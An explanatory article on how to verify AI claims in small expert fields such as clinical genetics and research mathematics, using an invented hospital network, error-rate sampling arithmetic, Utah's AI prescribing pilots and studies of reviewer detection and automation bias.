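# Relying on AI output in specialised fields with few qualified reviewers

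## Who can check an AI's claims in a specialised field

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make technical claims that few people can judge, for example that a particular genetic variant explains a child's illness, that a piece of software has a security hole, or that a famous conjecture in geometry is false. Someone should check these claims before a doctor treats the child or other mathematicians build on the result. In a large profession, getting a claim checked is mostly a matter of paying reviewers for their time, but a small field may have only five people who can do it, all of whom have other jobs.

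### Terms and a running example

*Verification* means using evidence independent of an AI system to establish whether its claim is correct enough to act on. Asking the system whether it is sure is not verification, and neither is finding its explanation persuasive. A *qualified reviewer* is a person with the knowledge to judge a claim in the field and, where the law requires one, a licence. *Reliance* means acting on an output, or building further work on it, as though it were correct, whether or not anyone has verified it.

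In this invented example, a network of hospitals sequences the DNA of patients with unexplained illnesses. An AI system goes through each patient's results and medical record and writes a report naming the variant (a place where the patient's DNA differs from the usual sequence) that it identifies as the cause. Five clinical geneticists, doctors who specialise in inherited disease, can judge these reports. They also see patients, so each has about ten hours a week for review. The figures below are also invented, and are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

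| Term | Meaning | In the invented network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume (V) | outputs that need review in a period | 40 reports a week |
| Review time per item (L) | qualified hours that one output takes | 2 hours |
| Verification capacity (C) | hours of qualified review available in the period, at the depth required | 50 hours a week |
| Error rate (p) | share of outputs with a serious error before review | 5%, or 2 reports in an average week |
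| Coverage | share of outputs that a qualified reviewer checks at the required depth | at most 25 of the 40 reports |
| Detection rate (r) | share of serious errors in checked outputs that the reviewer finds | 70% |

A serious error is one that would change what somebody does, such as blaming a harmless variant and so ending the search for the real cause.

Even if the five geneticists found 80 hours a week and checked every report, they would still miss 30% of the serious errors, and about 30 faulty reports a year would go out with a reviewer's approval. The 5% error rate is also an assumption. A real network would have to estimate this rate, p, by checking outputs, which uses up the same scarce reviewer hours.

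### Why checking can cost as much as producing

Some AI outputs include everything needed to check them. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the company's model Claude Fable had helped to find. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Under the conjecture, if a quantity computed from the map, its Jacobian determinant, has the same nonzero value everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote out the check for the new three-variable map. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo that,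 because it would have to send one point back to three places.

A student can confirm this with pencil and paper. Finding the map was harder because, by Tao's count, about 1,299 equations had to hold at once, with far fewer coefficients free to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

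Most technical claims can't be checked with a short calculation. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model used methods from algebraic number theory to disprove a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that nine mathematicians verified and explained the disproof. Liu also describes a 108-page manuscript, posted in August 2026, on whether the six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure. Experts were still going through the construction in November, although by then one mathematician had formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a program confirms each step.

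Checking a written argument takes hours because the reviewer has to rebuild the reasoning, including steps the author left out as routine, since any of those may contain the mistake. Approving a document also takes longer than faulting it, because a reviewer can stop at the first fatal error but has to check everything before concluding there are none. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, draw a related distinction between finding an error, which requires searching a whole solution, and judging an error that someone else has pointed out, which requires looking at only one place.

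Software can confirm that a variant named in a genetic report is in the sequencing data, but deciding whether it explains the patient's seizures takes judgement, based on the research literature and on how the patient's symptoms compare with other cases. Petty, Siewert and Sorci (2026), in *Perspectives of Clinical Genetics in Wisconsin*, interviewed twelve physicians in the field, one of whom described hours of preparatory reading for every patient seen in clinic. Two hours is a reasonable guess for the time needed to check each report.

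AI has made research far cheaper to produce. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that wrote complete research papers for about $15 each. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro "thinking", whereas expert review of a major result typically takes months or years. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets an average result against a major one, but that difference can't account for so large a gap.

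One option is to ask only for answers that a program can check. The research group Epoch AI did this for its collection of unsolved problems because judging written mathematics is laborious and error-prone even for humans, according to its *FrontierMath*. Mathematicians then have to do the work in advance, devising each problem and its checking program. In July 2026 Epoch AI dropped two problems after deciding that their checking programs would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

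Readers could once use the quality of the writing as an easy first filter. Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that a terrible mathematician would also have been a terrible mathematical writer who stressed the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) extend the point to figures, equations and citations, arguing that polish becomes weaker evidence of reliability as it becomes easier to produce. Polish may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and look less hard for evidence against it.

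Unintelligible writing also seems to be becoming a less reliable sign that a proof is wrong. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who opened one of the 722 manuscripts, on a favourite problem, and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have rejected it. That would have been a sensible rule for a human author's paper, but here it could discard a correct proof, so a reader who wants to know whether the proof is correct still has to work through it.

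### What a small expert community changes

The American Board of Medical Specialties (2025) counted 1,025,104 certified specialists in the United States in June 2025. Of these, 2,890, or about one in 355, were in medical genetics and genomics, including laboratory specialists. In *Genetic Services* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office reported about 1,240 certified medical geneticists, which appears to be a narrower group.

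The pool of qualified reviewers shrinks further as the question becomes more specialised. For inherited disorders of metabolism, the relevant certificate is in medical biochemical genetics. The American Board of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ABMGG, 2026) has issued 197 of these certificates in its history, and some of the holders have presumably retired.

The pool of qualified reviewers can be even smaller in research mathematics. The mathematicians who contributed problems to Epoch AI's collection estimated how many people had ever seriously attempted each one, and their answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. People who haven't attempted a problem can learn enough to judge a solution, but they start with less knowledge of it.

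Five reviewers is an ordinary size for a network. *Clinical genetic services in the Emilia-Romagna region, Italy* records 25 clinical geneticists across six areas in January 2021, or about four per area. *Strengthening Medical Genetics and Genomic Medicine in Colombia* reports that the country's professional association has 42 board-certified medical geneticists, some of whom work abroad.

These groups cannot grow quickly, even with more money. *European training requirements for the specialty of medical genetics* compares the rules in 17 countries as of 2022. Most require at least four years of specialist training, and Hungary, Austria and Sweden require five or six. Almost all also require time in other branches of medicine, usually between six months and two years. A hospital that takes on a trainee at the end of 2026 will have a reviewer in about 2031. The number of clinical geneticists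 certified in the United States is not growing much either. It was 104 in both the 2019 and 2023 examination rounds and 102 in 2025, and the board's figures show a round only every second year.

In a group this small, losing one person matters. ABMGG's *Number of certified specialists* (2024) lists three clinical geneticists in Kansas, five in Idaho and none in Alaska. One retirement in Kansas would remove a third of the state's clinical geneticists. In the invented network, one departure would cut the weekly hours from 50 to 40, so the network would check five fewer reports each week until a replacement arrived.

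The field has little spare capacity to absorb such a loss. Its professional college, ACMG (2023), told the US Senate that patients often wait up to a year to see a clinical geneticist, so time spent checking reports is time taken from waiting patients. Lyon, Maiese and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 medical genetics workforce in the United States*, surveyed 3,070 people across the genetics professions, most of them genetic counsellors. More than half worked over 40 hours a week and about a third reported some burnout, but 94% had no plans to leave the field within the year. This makes a mass exit seem unlikely, but a group of three is still vulnerable to a single departure.

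Small groups also tend to think alike. Nine of the twelve physicians whom Petty and colleagues interviewed had done some of their training at the University of Wisconsin. The researchers had recruited people with ties to that university, so the proportion is weak evidence about the profession at large, but a hospital network that hires locally will also have many physicians who trained at the same place. One interviewee said there is always someone happy to talk over an unfamiliar case. This is good for patients, but it also means that a second opinion may come from the person who taught the first reviewer, or who discussed the case with them last week.

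A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose two geneticists check each report and each finds 70% of serious errors. Out of 100 such errors, the first reviewer misses 30. If the second reviewer's blind spots are unrelated to the first's, the second finds 70% of those 30, and 9 errors survive. If both learned the same mistaken rule of thumb from the same teacher, the second may find none of the 30. Either way, the second review doubles the hours. With real pairs of reviewers, the number of surviving errors falls somewhere between 9 and 30, and the only way to find out where is to plant known errors or follow up cases later.

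Zong and Zhang would protect independence by having reviewers record a judgement before they see anyone else's, and by giving less weight to a reviewer who shares a laboratory, code or an AI model with the work under review. They describe the evidence on anonymity as mixed. One randomised trial found small benefits from hiding reviewers' identities from each other during discussion, and a conference's incident report documented the risks to reviewers after their names came out. Zong and Zhang propose that a governing body verify each reviewer privately and let the reviewer publish under a pseudonym.

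Anonymous review could work among thousands of machine-learning researchers. But if only four people have seriously tried a problem, someone who submits a proof can probably guess from the first technical remark which of them wrote the review. They may also be rivals, co-authors or former students of one another, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule could leave no reviewers.

### Rare errors and rare valid results

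A reviewer's task depends on how many of the outputs are right. In the genetics network, 95% of reports contain no serious error, and the reviewer's job is to find the few that do. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be correct about 38 of the 40 reports in an average week but would miss the two that could hurt someone. A false alarm is less serious because it only leads to a second look at the report.

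On hard open problems, most of an AI system's attempted solutions can be wrong. Liu describes a study in which Aletheia, a research system from Google DeepMind, autonomously solved four open Erdős problems out of 700. If 5% of a system's solutions are valid, someone who rejects them all unread is correct 95% of the time but misses every discovery. For this reason, Nie and colleagues do not judge a checking method by its accuracy. They would first cap the share of valid solutions that the method wrongly rejects, then count how many invalid ones it removes. Without any filter, an expert would read 20 solutions for each valid one, which would take 40 hours at two hours apiece. A filter can reduce that work, but a valid solution that it rejects may stay lost, which is worse than an expert wasting an afternoon on an invalid one.

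AI error rates do not divide neatly between medicine and mathematics, and they can change quickly. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own current research as a test, and Liu reports that experts judged about half of an OpenAI model's solutions correct. The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October were selected from its attempts at about 4,000 problems. Within days the company had withdrawn three and revised fourteen, a little over 2% of the total. The true error rate is at least that high and could be higher, because about half the manuscripts were unverified at release and few people had yet had time to read them. If the rate is close to 2%, a mathematician reading one of these manuscripts is, like the geneticist, looking for an occasional serious error in work that is mostly right. If it is 50%, the task is different, and nobody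 knew at the time of release which was the case.

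## How much checking is needed before relying on an output

### When a single review pays

Suppose the hospital network has one report in hand and has to decide whether a geneticist should check it. If nobody does, the expected loss is the chance of a serious error times the harm it would do, or p × harm. If a geneticist checks it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × harm, the part that he or she would miss, but the network has to pay for the review. Checking is worth the money when

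p × r × harm > cost of review.

With p at 5% and r at 70%, a review prevents on average 3.5% of the harm that a serious error would do. If two hours of a geneticist's time cost $200 (another invented figure), that harm must exceed $200 ÷ 0.035, or about $5,700, for the review to be worth its cost. An error that could put a child on the wrong drug for years would do far more harm than that, while one that would only add a line to an adult's family history may do less. The calculation assumes that the hospital corrects every error the reviewer finds and that false alarms cost nothing, which makes review look slightly better than it is.

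The $200 figure is too low when reviewers are scarce. The network can check only 25 of its 40 weekly reports, so reviewing one means leaving another unchecked. Suppose the least important report now getting a review could do $20,000 of harm, so that checking it prevents $700 of expected harm. Checking a report that could do $10,000 of harm instead would prevent only $350, even though that report is well above the $5,700 threshold. The actual threshold is therefore $20,000, and it will rise in any week with more dangerous cases.

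Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a threshold of the same kind for a team with a queue of work. Their reviewer glances at each AI draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and reads on only if that probability exceeds

cost of an hour of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from an escaped error).

An hour spent reviewing one draft delays everything else in the queue, so the chance of error that warrants a review rises as the queue gets longer. In one calculation, with parameters chosen for illustration, making risky drafts more common raised this threshold from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of error would have been reviewed before the change but not after. This policy is optimal for a reviewer in the model, but the paper did not test whether real reviewers follow it.

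The model also gives a review time for drafts above the threshold. Each further hour of review removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk, so review time grows only with the logarithm of the initial risk. In an example where an hour removes 86% of the risk, a draft at twice the threshold should get about 21 minutes of review and a draft at ten times the threshold about 69.

### Where the break-even rule fails

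The rule treats harm as an amount of money to average over many cases. A hospital may be able to absorb an average loss, but a patient who has an organ removed because of a faulty report can't get it back. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the state's trials of medical AI, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer could do great harm or harm that is hard to undo, and that it asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

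The rule also needs a value for p, the error rate, which the network may not know. The bar is about $28,600 if the error rate is 1% rather than 5%, and about $2,900 if it is 10%. Someone who has checked only a few dozen outputs can't tell these rates apart with much confidence.

A third problem arises when the people who pay for the review don't bear the harm. If the hospital would pay for only a tenth of the damage, it saves money by skipping review unless the harm exceeds $57,000. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah, capped damages in its terms of service at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. With a $200 cap and the genetics network's values for p and r, a review would save the company $7 in expected damages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed lifting the cap for renewals under the state's trial.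 A company has other reasons to avoid errors, including its reputation and the state's power to end the trial, but a review can save it so little in damages that a regulator might not let it decide how much to check.

### What a run of clean reviews shows

The network also learns more about p from each review, a benefit the break-even rule leaves out. If it never checks its low-harm reports, it won't learn how often they are wrong.

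Suppose reviewers check a random sample of n outputs and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of drawing n correct outputs in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the statement "the error rate is under 1%" at 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a system with a 1% error rate would produce so clean a run at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

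The network therefore needs 299 reviews without an error. To support an error rate under 0.1%, it would need 2,995. As an approximation, n reviews without an error support an error rate under 3/n. The 95% confidence level means that a system that is too unreliable would pass this check at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular system is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the network had reason to believe beforehand.

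The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer never misses an error. If a share p of outputs contain a serious error and the reviewer finds 70% of them (r = 0.7), the reviewer will report errors in only p × r of the outputs. So 299 clean reviews show that p × r is under 1%, which means the error rate p is under 1.43% (1% ÷ 0.7). To show that p is under 1%, the network needs 427 clean reviews.

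| To support an error rate | Clean reviews, if reviewers find every error | Weeks at 25 a week | Clean reviews, if reviewers find 70% | Weeks at 25 a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| under 5% | 59 | 2.4 | 85 | 3.4 |
| under 1% | 299 | 12 | 427 | 17 |
| under 0.1% | 2,995 | 120 | 4,279 | 171 |

The invented AI system would probably fail this test within two weeks, because with a 5% error rate, the geneticists would find a serious error in about one review in 29. One error doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%, but a plan that tolerates one error needs 473 reviews, or 19 weeks. If the network wants to use that plan, it should choose it before starting, because extending the sample whenever an error turns up gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

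The sample also has to be random. Geneticists who pick the reports that look suspicious will find more errors per hour, but the error rate they find won't apply to the reports they didn't check. The network therefore has to divide its 50 hours between checking suspicious reports to catch errors and checking random ones to estimate the error rate.

More reviews can't help with an error that the reviewer has no way of recognising. The 70% is an average, and reviewers may nearly always find some kinds of mistake and never find others. If a geneticist believes an outdated claim about a gene, 3,000 clean reviews by that geneticist are no evidence that the outputs are free of errors based on that claim.

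### When the system or the cases change

A run of reviews that find no errors is evidence about one version of a system working on one mix of cases. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same small diagnostic model on several sets of patients. It was right in 84% of cases from seven common acute conditions but only 48% of cases from across the medical specialties. On 181 liver cancer cases, its accuracy was 92% with the full records and 79% when the researchers removed the imaging. A hospital that had measured only the 92% would have overestimated the model's accuracy in a clinic where scans often arrive late.

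A rule change by Utah's regulators addresses this problem. Doctronic could originally ask to move to lighter review once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medications. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, 25 clean reviews in each would have supported only the claim that the group's error rate was under about 11%. With 250 clean reviews in each group, that limit falls to about 1.2%.

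A model update raises the same difficulty. The new version may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not, so the count of clean reviews should in principle restart from zero. To establish "under 0.1%", the genetics network would need the same version to stay in service for 120 weeks, which is a long time for an AI product. The network could save some work by running its already checked cases through the new version and reviewing only the reports that changed. That would catch many new mistakes with little extra reviewing, but the result would look better than it should if the developer had used those cases to tune the update.

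### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers can use capture-recapture to estimate how many errors they both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two geneticists separately read the same batch of reports. The first finds 12 serious errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that he or she finds about half of all errors. If those 10 are half of the total, there are about 20 errors in the batch:

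12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Between them the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain.

The estimate assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other error to be found by the second. This is hard to achieve in a small field. Suppose there are 20 errors and the reviewers again find 12 and 10, but they trained together and notice the same things, so 9 errors are on both lists. The formula gives 12 × 10 ÷ 9, or about 13. The reviewers have already found 13 different errors, so the estimate implies that almost none remain, when 7 do. Even without shared training, both reviewers will tend to find the errors that are easiest to spot. The method therefore usually underestimates the number of errors, and it is safer to treat its figure as a minimum.

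It also takes a lot of reviewers' time. At a 5% error rate, the network would need about 400 reports to get 20 errors. Two reviewers spending two hours each per report would use 1,600 hours, which is all five geneticists' review time for 32 weeks. With fewer errors, the result depends too much on chance. For example, if one reviewer finds 4 errors and the other finds 3, the estimated total is 6 if two of those errors were found by both, but 12 if only one was.

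The second reviewer must also read the reports that the first one approved. This wasn't done for Doctronic's early results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, and that in 97% of cases either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate. But the second physician looked only at cases where the first had asked for more information. These second reviews mostly showed that the first physician had been too cautious. They couldn't uncover a dangerous renewal that the first had approved.

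### Utah's acne pilot as a staged scheme

Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatments to adults in Utah without a doctor writing the prescription. Patients answer medical questions and photograph their faces, and the AI scores the acne and picks a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients at each stage of review, and the state's account describes how the physicians' role changes. The last two columns of the table below give the results of the zero-failure calculation for the cases reviewed so far.

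| Stage | Physician review | If reviewers find no errors, error rate is | If they also miss 30% of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 patients | two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | under about 3% | under about 4.2% |
| Next 400 | weekly review, after the AI has issued the prescription | under about 0.6% (all 500) | under about 0.85% |
| After 500 | monthly sample of at least 10% | depends on the number of patients | depends on the number of patients |

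These statements apply to later patients, since physicians will have read all of the first 500 prescriptions. They hold only if later patients resemble the early ones, and people who sign up in the first weeks of a trial may well be unusual.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) sets out two conditions for Nolla to advance. The AI's prescriptions must agree with the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the AI must miss no "hard stops", meaning cases where it should have blocked the prescription or sent the patient to a physician because the drug is unsuitable for them. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would satisfy the first condition, but would also be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run disagreement rate of about 10%. Many disagreements will be harmless differences of opinion, so the rate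 of serious error is probably far below 10%, but it can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone.

The hard-stop condition covers the cases that matter most, such as a pregnant patient, but only patients who have a hard stop provide evidence of whether the AI recognises one. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the AI catches all ten, this shows only that it misses fewer than about 26% of hard stops. The state could get more evidence with little effort by testing the system on invented patients with known hard stops. The state already has outside auditors stress-test the safeguards of its clinical pilots.

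Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, its chief medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Finding no errors in 10,000 cases would support an error rate under 0.03%. But according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, Nolla reports more than 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests. If that figure comes from the same cases, there could have been up to 400 disagreements, and their seriousness would matter more than their number.

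Before the 100th patient, a physician who finds an error can stop the prescription. Afterwards, the patient may have used the cream for several days before anyone reads the case, so a review can limit the harm and improve the next decision but can't prevent the error. This seems reasonable for acne, because the drugs are all topical and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If a quick review costs $20, the error rate is 3% and the physician finds 70% of errors, review is worth the money only when an error would do more than about $950 of harm. Most wrong acne creams would do less harm than that, and the hard stops are meant to catch the ones that might do more.

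After the 500th patient, the reviews serve mainly to warn of a rise in errors. If Nolla issued 300 prescriptions a month, physicians read 30 of them, and the serious error rate rose to 2%, the month's sample would include at least one serious error 45% of the time. Reviewers who miss 30% of errors would notice one 34% of the time. After an update, collecting another 299 reviews at that pace would take ten months. Other signals may be faster, since patients have weekly check-ins with the app and can reach a physician at any hour. Companies in the state's pilots must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything. These signals work well for problems the patient can see, such as a rash, but less well for an error that nobody notices for a year.

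Doctronic's trial has larger early stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Finding no errors in all 1,250 would support an error rate below 0.24%. This limit is stricter than Nolla's 0.6%, as it should be for a drug list that includes blood thinners, but it would still allow about one serious error in every 420 blood thinner renewals, which would be alarming.

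### Stakes, measured error rates or human practice

Utah's doctors and regulators have argued publicly about what should determine how much checking is needed. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic trial, which the board had learned of only after it began. The board argued that a licensed clinician must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works at every refill. On this view, the amount of review should depend on the stakes, and a good record doesn't justify less of it. In May, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a related objection to schemes that move from continuous to occasional review. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for continued physician oversight.

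The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the trial, pointing out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety in each phase before getting lighter review in the next. Under this approach, the measured error rate determines how much review is needed, and the trial is a way to measure it. This is an advantage over the board's position, under which it is hard to say what result could justify less review. The weakness is that the early figures came from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample, although the state has since begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents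 and said it was too soon for firm conclusions.

The office's May memorandum makes a third argument, based on current practice. Critics wanted Doctronic to consult a patient's full medical record before each renewal. The office replied that many human prescribers don't do this either. Covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue some refills from the dispensing history alone. The office also considered the harm to patients who go without their medicine, citing an estimate that about 125,000 people die each year in the United States from not taking drugs as prescribed. Faster refills would prevent only some unknown fraction of these deaths, but a rule based only on the AI's errors would leave them out.

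The memorandum concedes that the comparison is only a partial defence. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine one, but the AI can do neither. A full record also matters most in long-term illness, because the right dose depends on how the patient's kidneys or blood pressure have changed. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records. It also asked that patients on certain blood thinners see a physician at about 90 days, and that flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, be removed from the list.

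Average error rates also don't show whether errors are scattered or concentrated. Human prescribers make different mistakes from one another, but a single AI system can repeat the same mistake for every patient with the same combination of drugs. If the system has a 1% error rate, its errors might be scattered, or it might be wrong about every patient with one uncommon condition. A random sample could easily contain none of those patients.

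The state's approach is the most convincing of the three for acne cream, where a few hundred reviews can show that the error rate is below a level most people would accept. It becomes less convincing as the tolerable error rate falls, because the number of reviews needed rises in proportion and soon exceeds what a small group can do. For the riskiest genetic reports, the five geneticists could not show that the AI was safe enough to use alone before its next update, so the board's rule of checking each one is better. The comparison with human practice matters more for the 15 reports a week that the geneticists have no time to check. If a patient would otherwise wait a year to see a geneticist, an unchecked report may be better than none, provided the doctor receiving it knows nobody has checked it and does nothing irreversible because of it.

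## What qualified reviewers find and what they miss

The five geneticists in the invented network find 70% of the serious errors in the reports they check. Real reviewers often find a smaller share in experiments where the researchers know where the errors are, although this depends heavily on the kind of error and on what the reviewer can compare the document with.

### Errors planted in journal papers

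In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. None of the 221 who responded found more than five errors. The median was two, and 16% found no errors. In a similar experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers missed about two thirds of the ten major errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) describes a larger trial, in which Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

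These reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the major errors, far below 70%. Part of the gap comes from the task, since a journal reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection and stop reading. A reviewer with a separate 29% chance of spotting each error in a paper with nine would also find at least one 95% of the time. A faulty genetic report may contain only one serious error, so the geneticist has only one chance to notice that something is wrong.

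Careless reading probably explains some of the misses. If every reviewer in Godlee's experiment had a one-in-four chance of spotting each error, about 10% would have found none of the eight, but 16% did. More recently, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that experimenters had inserted at a major machine-learning conference, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

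Reviewers do much better when they have something to compare the text with. *For the record*, a survey of research on voice technology in clinics, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone correcting a dictated note can presumably go back to the recording or remember what the doctor said. Omissions were harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. AI reviewers have this problem too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested them on 100 planted errors, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. A genetic report can likewise be accurate in everything it states but leave out a more likely variant.

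### Experts who see an AI's answer

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and put errors in some of the drafts. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, Epocrates reports, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

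Automation bias can also make experts perform worse than they would alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a systematically biased AI. Among the 457 clinicians in the original 2023 results, accuracy was 73% without AI, and the biased advice lowered it by about 11 percentage points.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those 48 the physician gave up the right answer.

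Most of these reversals happened when the AI's sources looked convincing. Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The samples are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so those questions may also have been harder.

Other experiments report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments with AI advice (about 7%). *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which 12 observations (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from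 adopting wrong advice. The same calculation for Chanda's physicians would give 17 of 736, or 2.3%.

All three percentages include cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. They can help a hospital decide whether the AI does more good than harm, but the genetics network needs to know what its reviewers do when the AI is wrong, because it relies on them to catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and Chanda's physicians had initially been right, the physicians deferred to it 35% of the time.

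Experts also reject correct advice. Chanda's physicians did not adopt the AI's answer in about 36% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but did not clearly do better than the AI alone. A geneticist who disagrees with a report may therefore be wrong, and the network may overestimate the AI's error rate if it counts every disagreement as an AI error.

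### Rare errors

According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey traced automation bias, and the related habit of complacency, to how people divide their attention. This would help explain why people check less closely when a system usually works. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, draws the same conclusion about reviewers of AI output, citing a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

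These percentages won't carry over to the network, because searching a picture for a hammer is a different task from following an argument about a gene, but the same effect could easily occur there. Each geneticist checks about five reports a week, and at a 5% error rate would encounter a serious error about once every four weeks. If the AI improved to a 1% error rate, it would be about once every 20 weeks. A geneticist who misses an error also gets no signal that anything went wrong, and may conclude that quick reading is good enough.

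Naito argues that more accurate AI could therefore be more expensive to verify. Each error may cost more to find, but the patients could still be better off. Suppose the error rate fell from 5% to 1% and the geneticists, growing less alert, found only 50% of errors instead of 70%. The serious errors left in every 100 checked reports would still fall from 1.5 to 0.5. But if the error rate fell only to 4%, the same drop in detection would leave 2 serious errors per 100 reports, more than before the AI improved.

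### Too little time

Patent examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion, so their work is good evidence of how time affects review. Naito cites a 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman, which found that promoted examiners searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less valid on average. These examiners were more experienced, which should have improved their work, so the lost hours are the more likely cause.

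*Stuck on Suggestions* found a smaller effect from time pressure. Experts gave in to wrong advice about as often as they did without it. Their estimates seemed further off when they gave in, but there were too few of these cases for a proper statistical test. Estimating a proportion of cells by eye may also give experts less work to skip than a patent search does.

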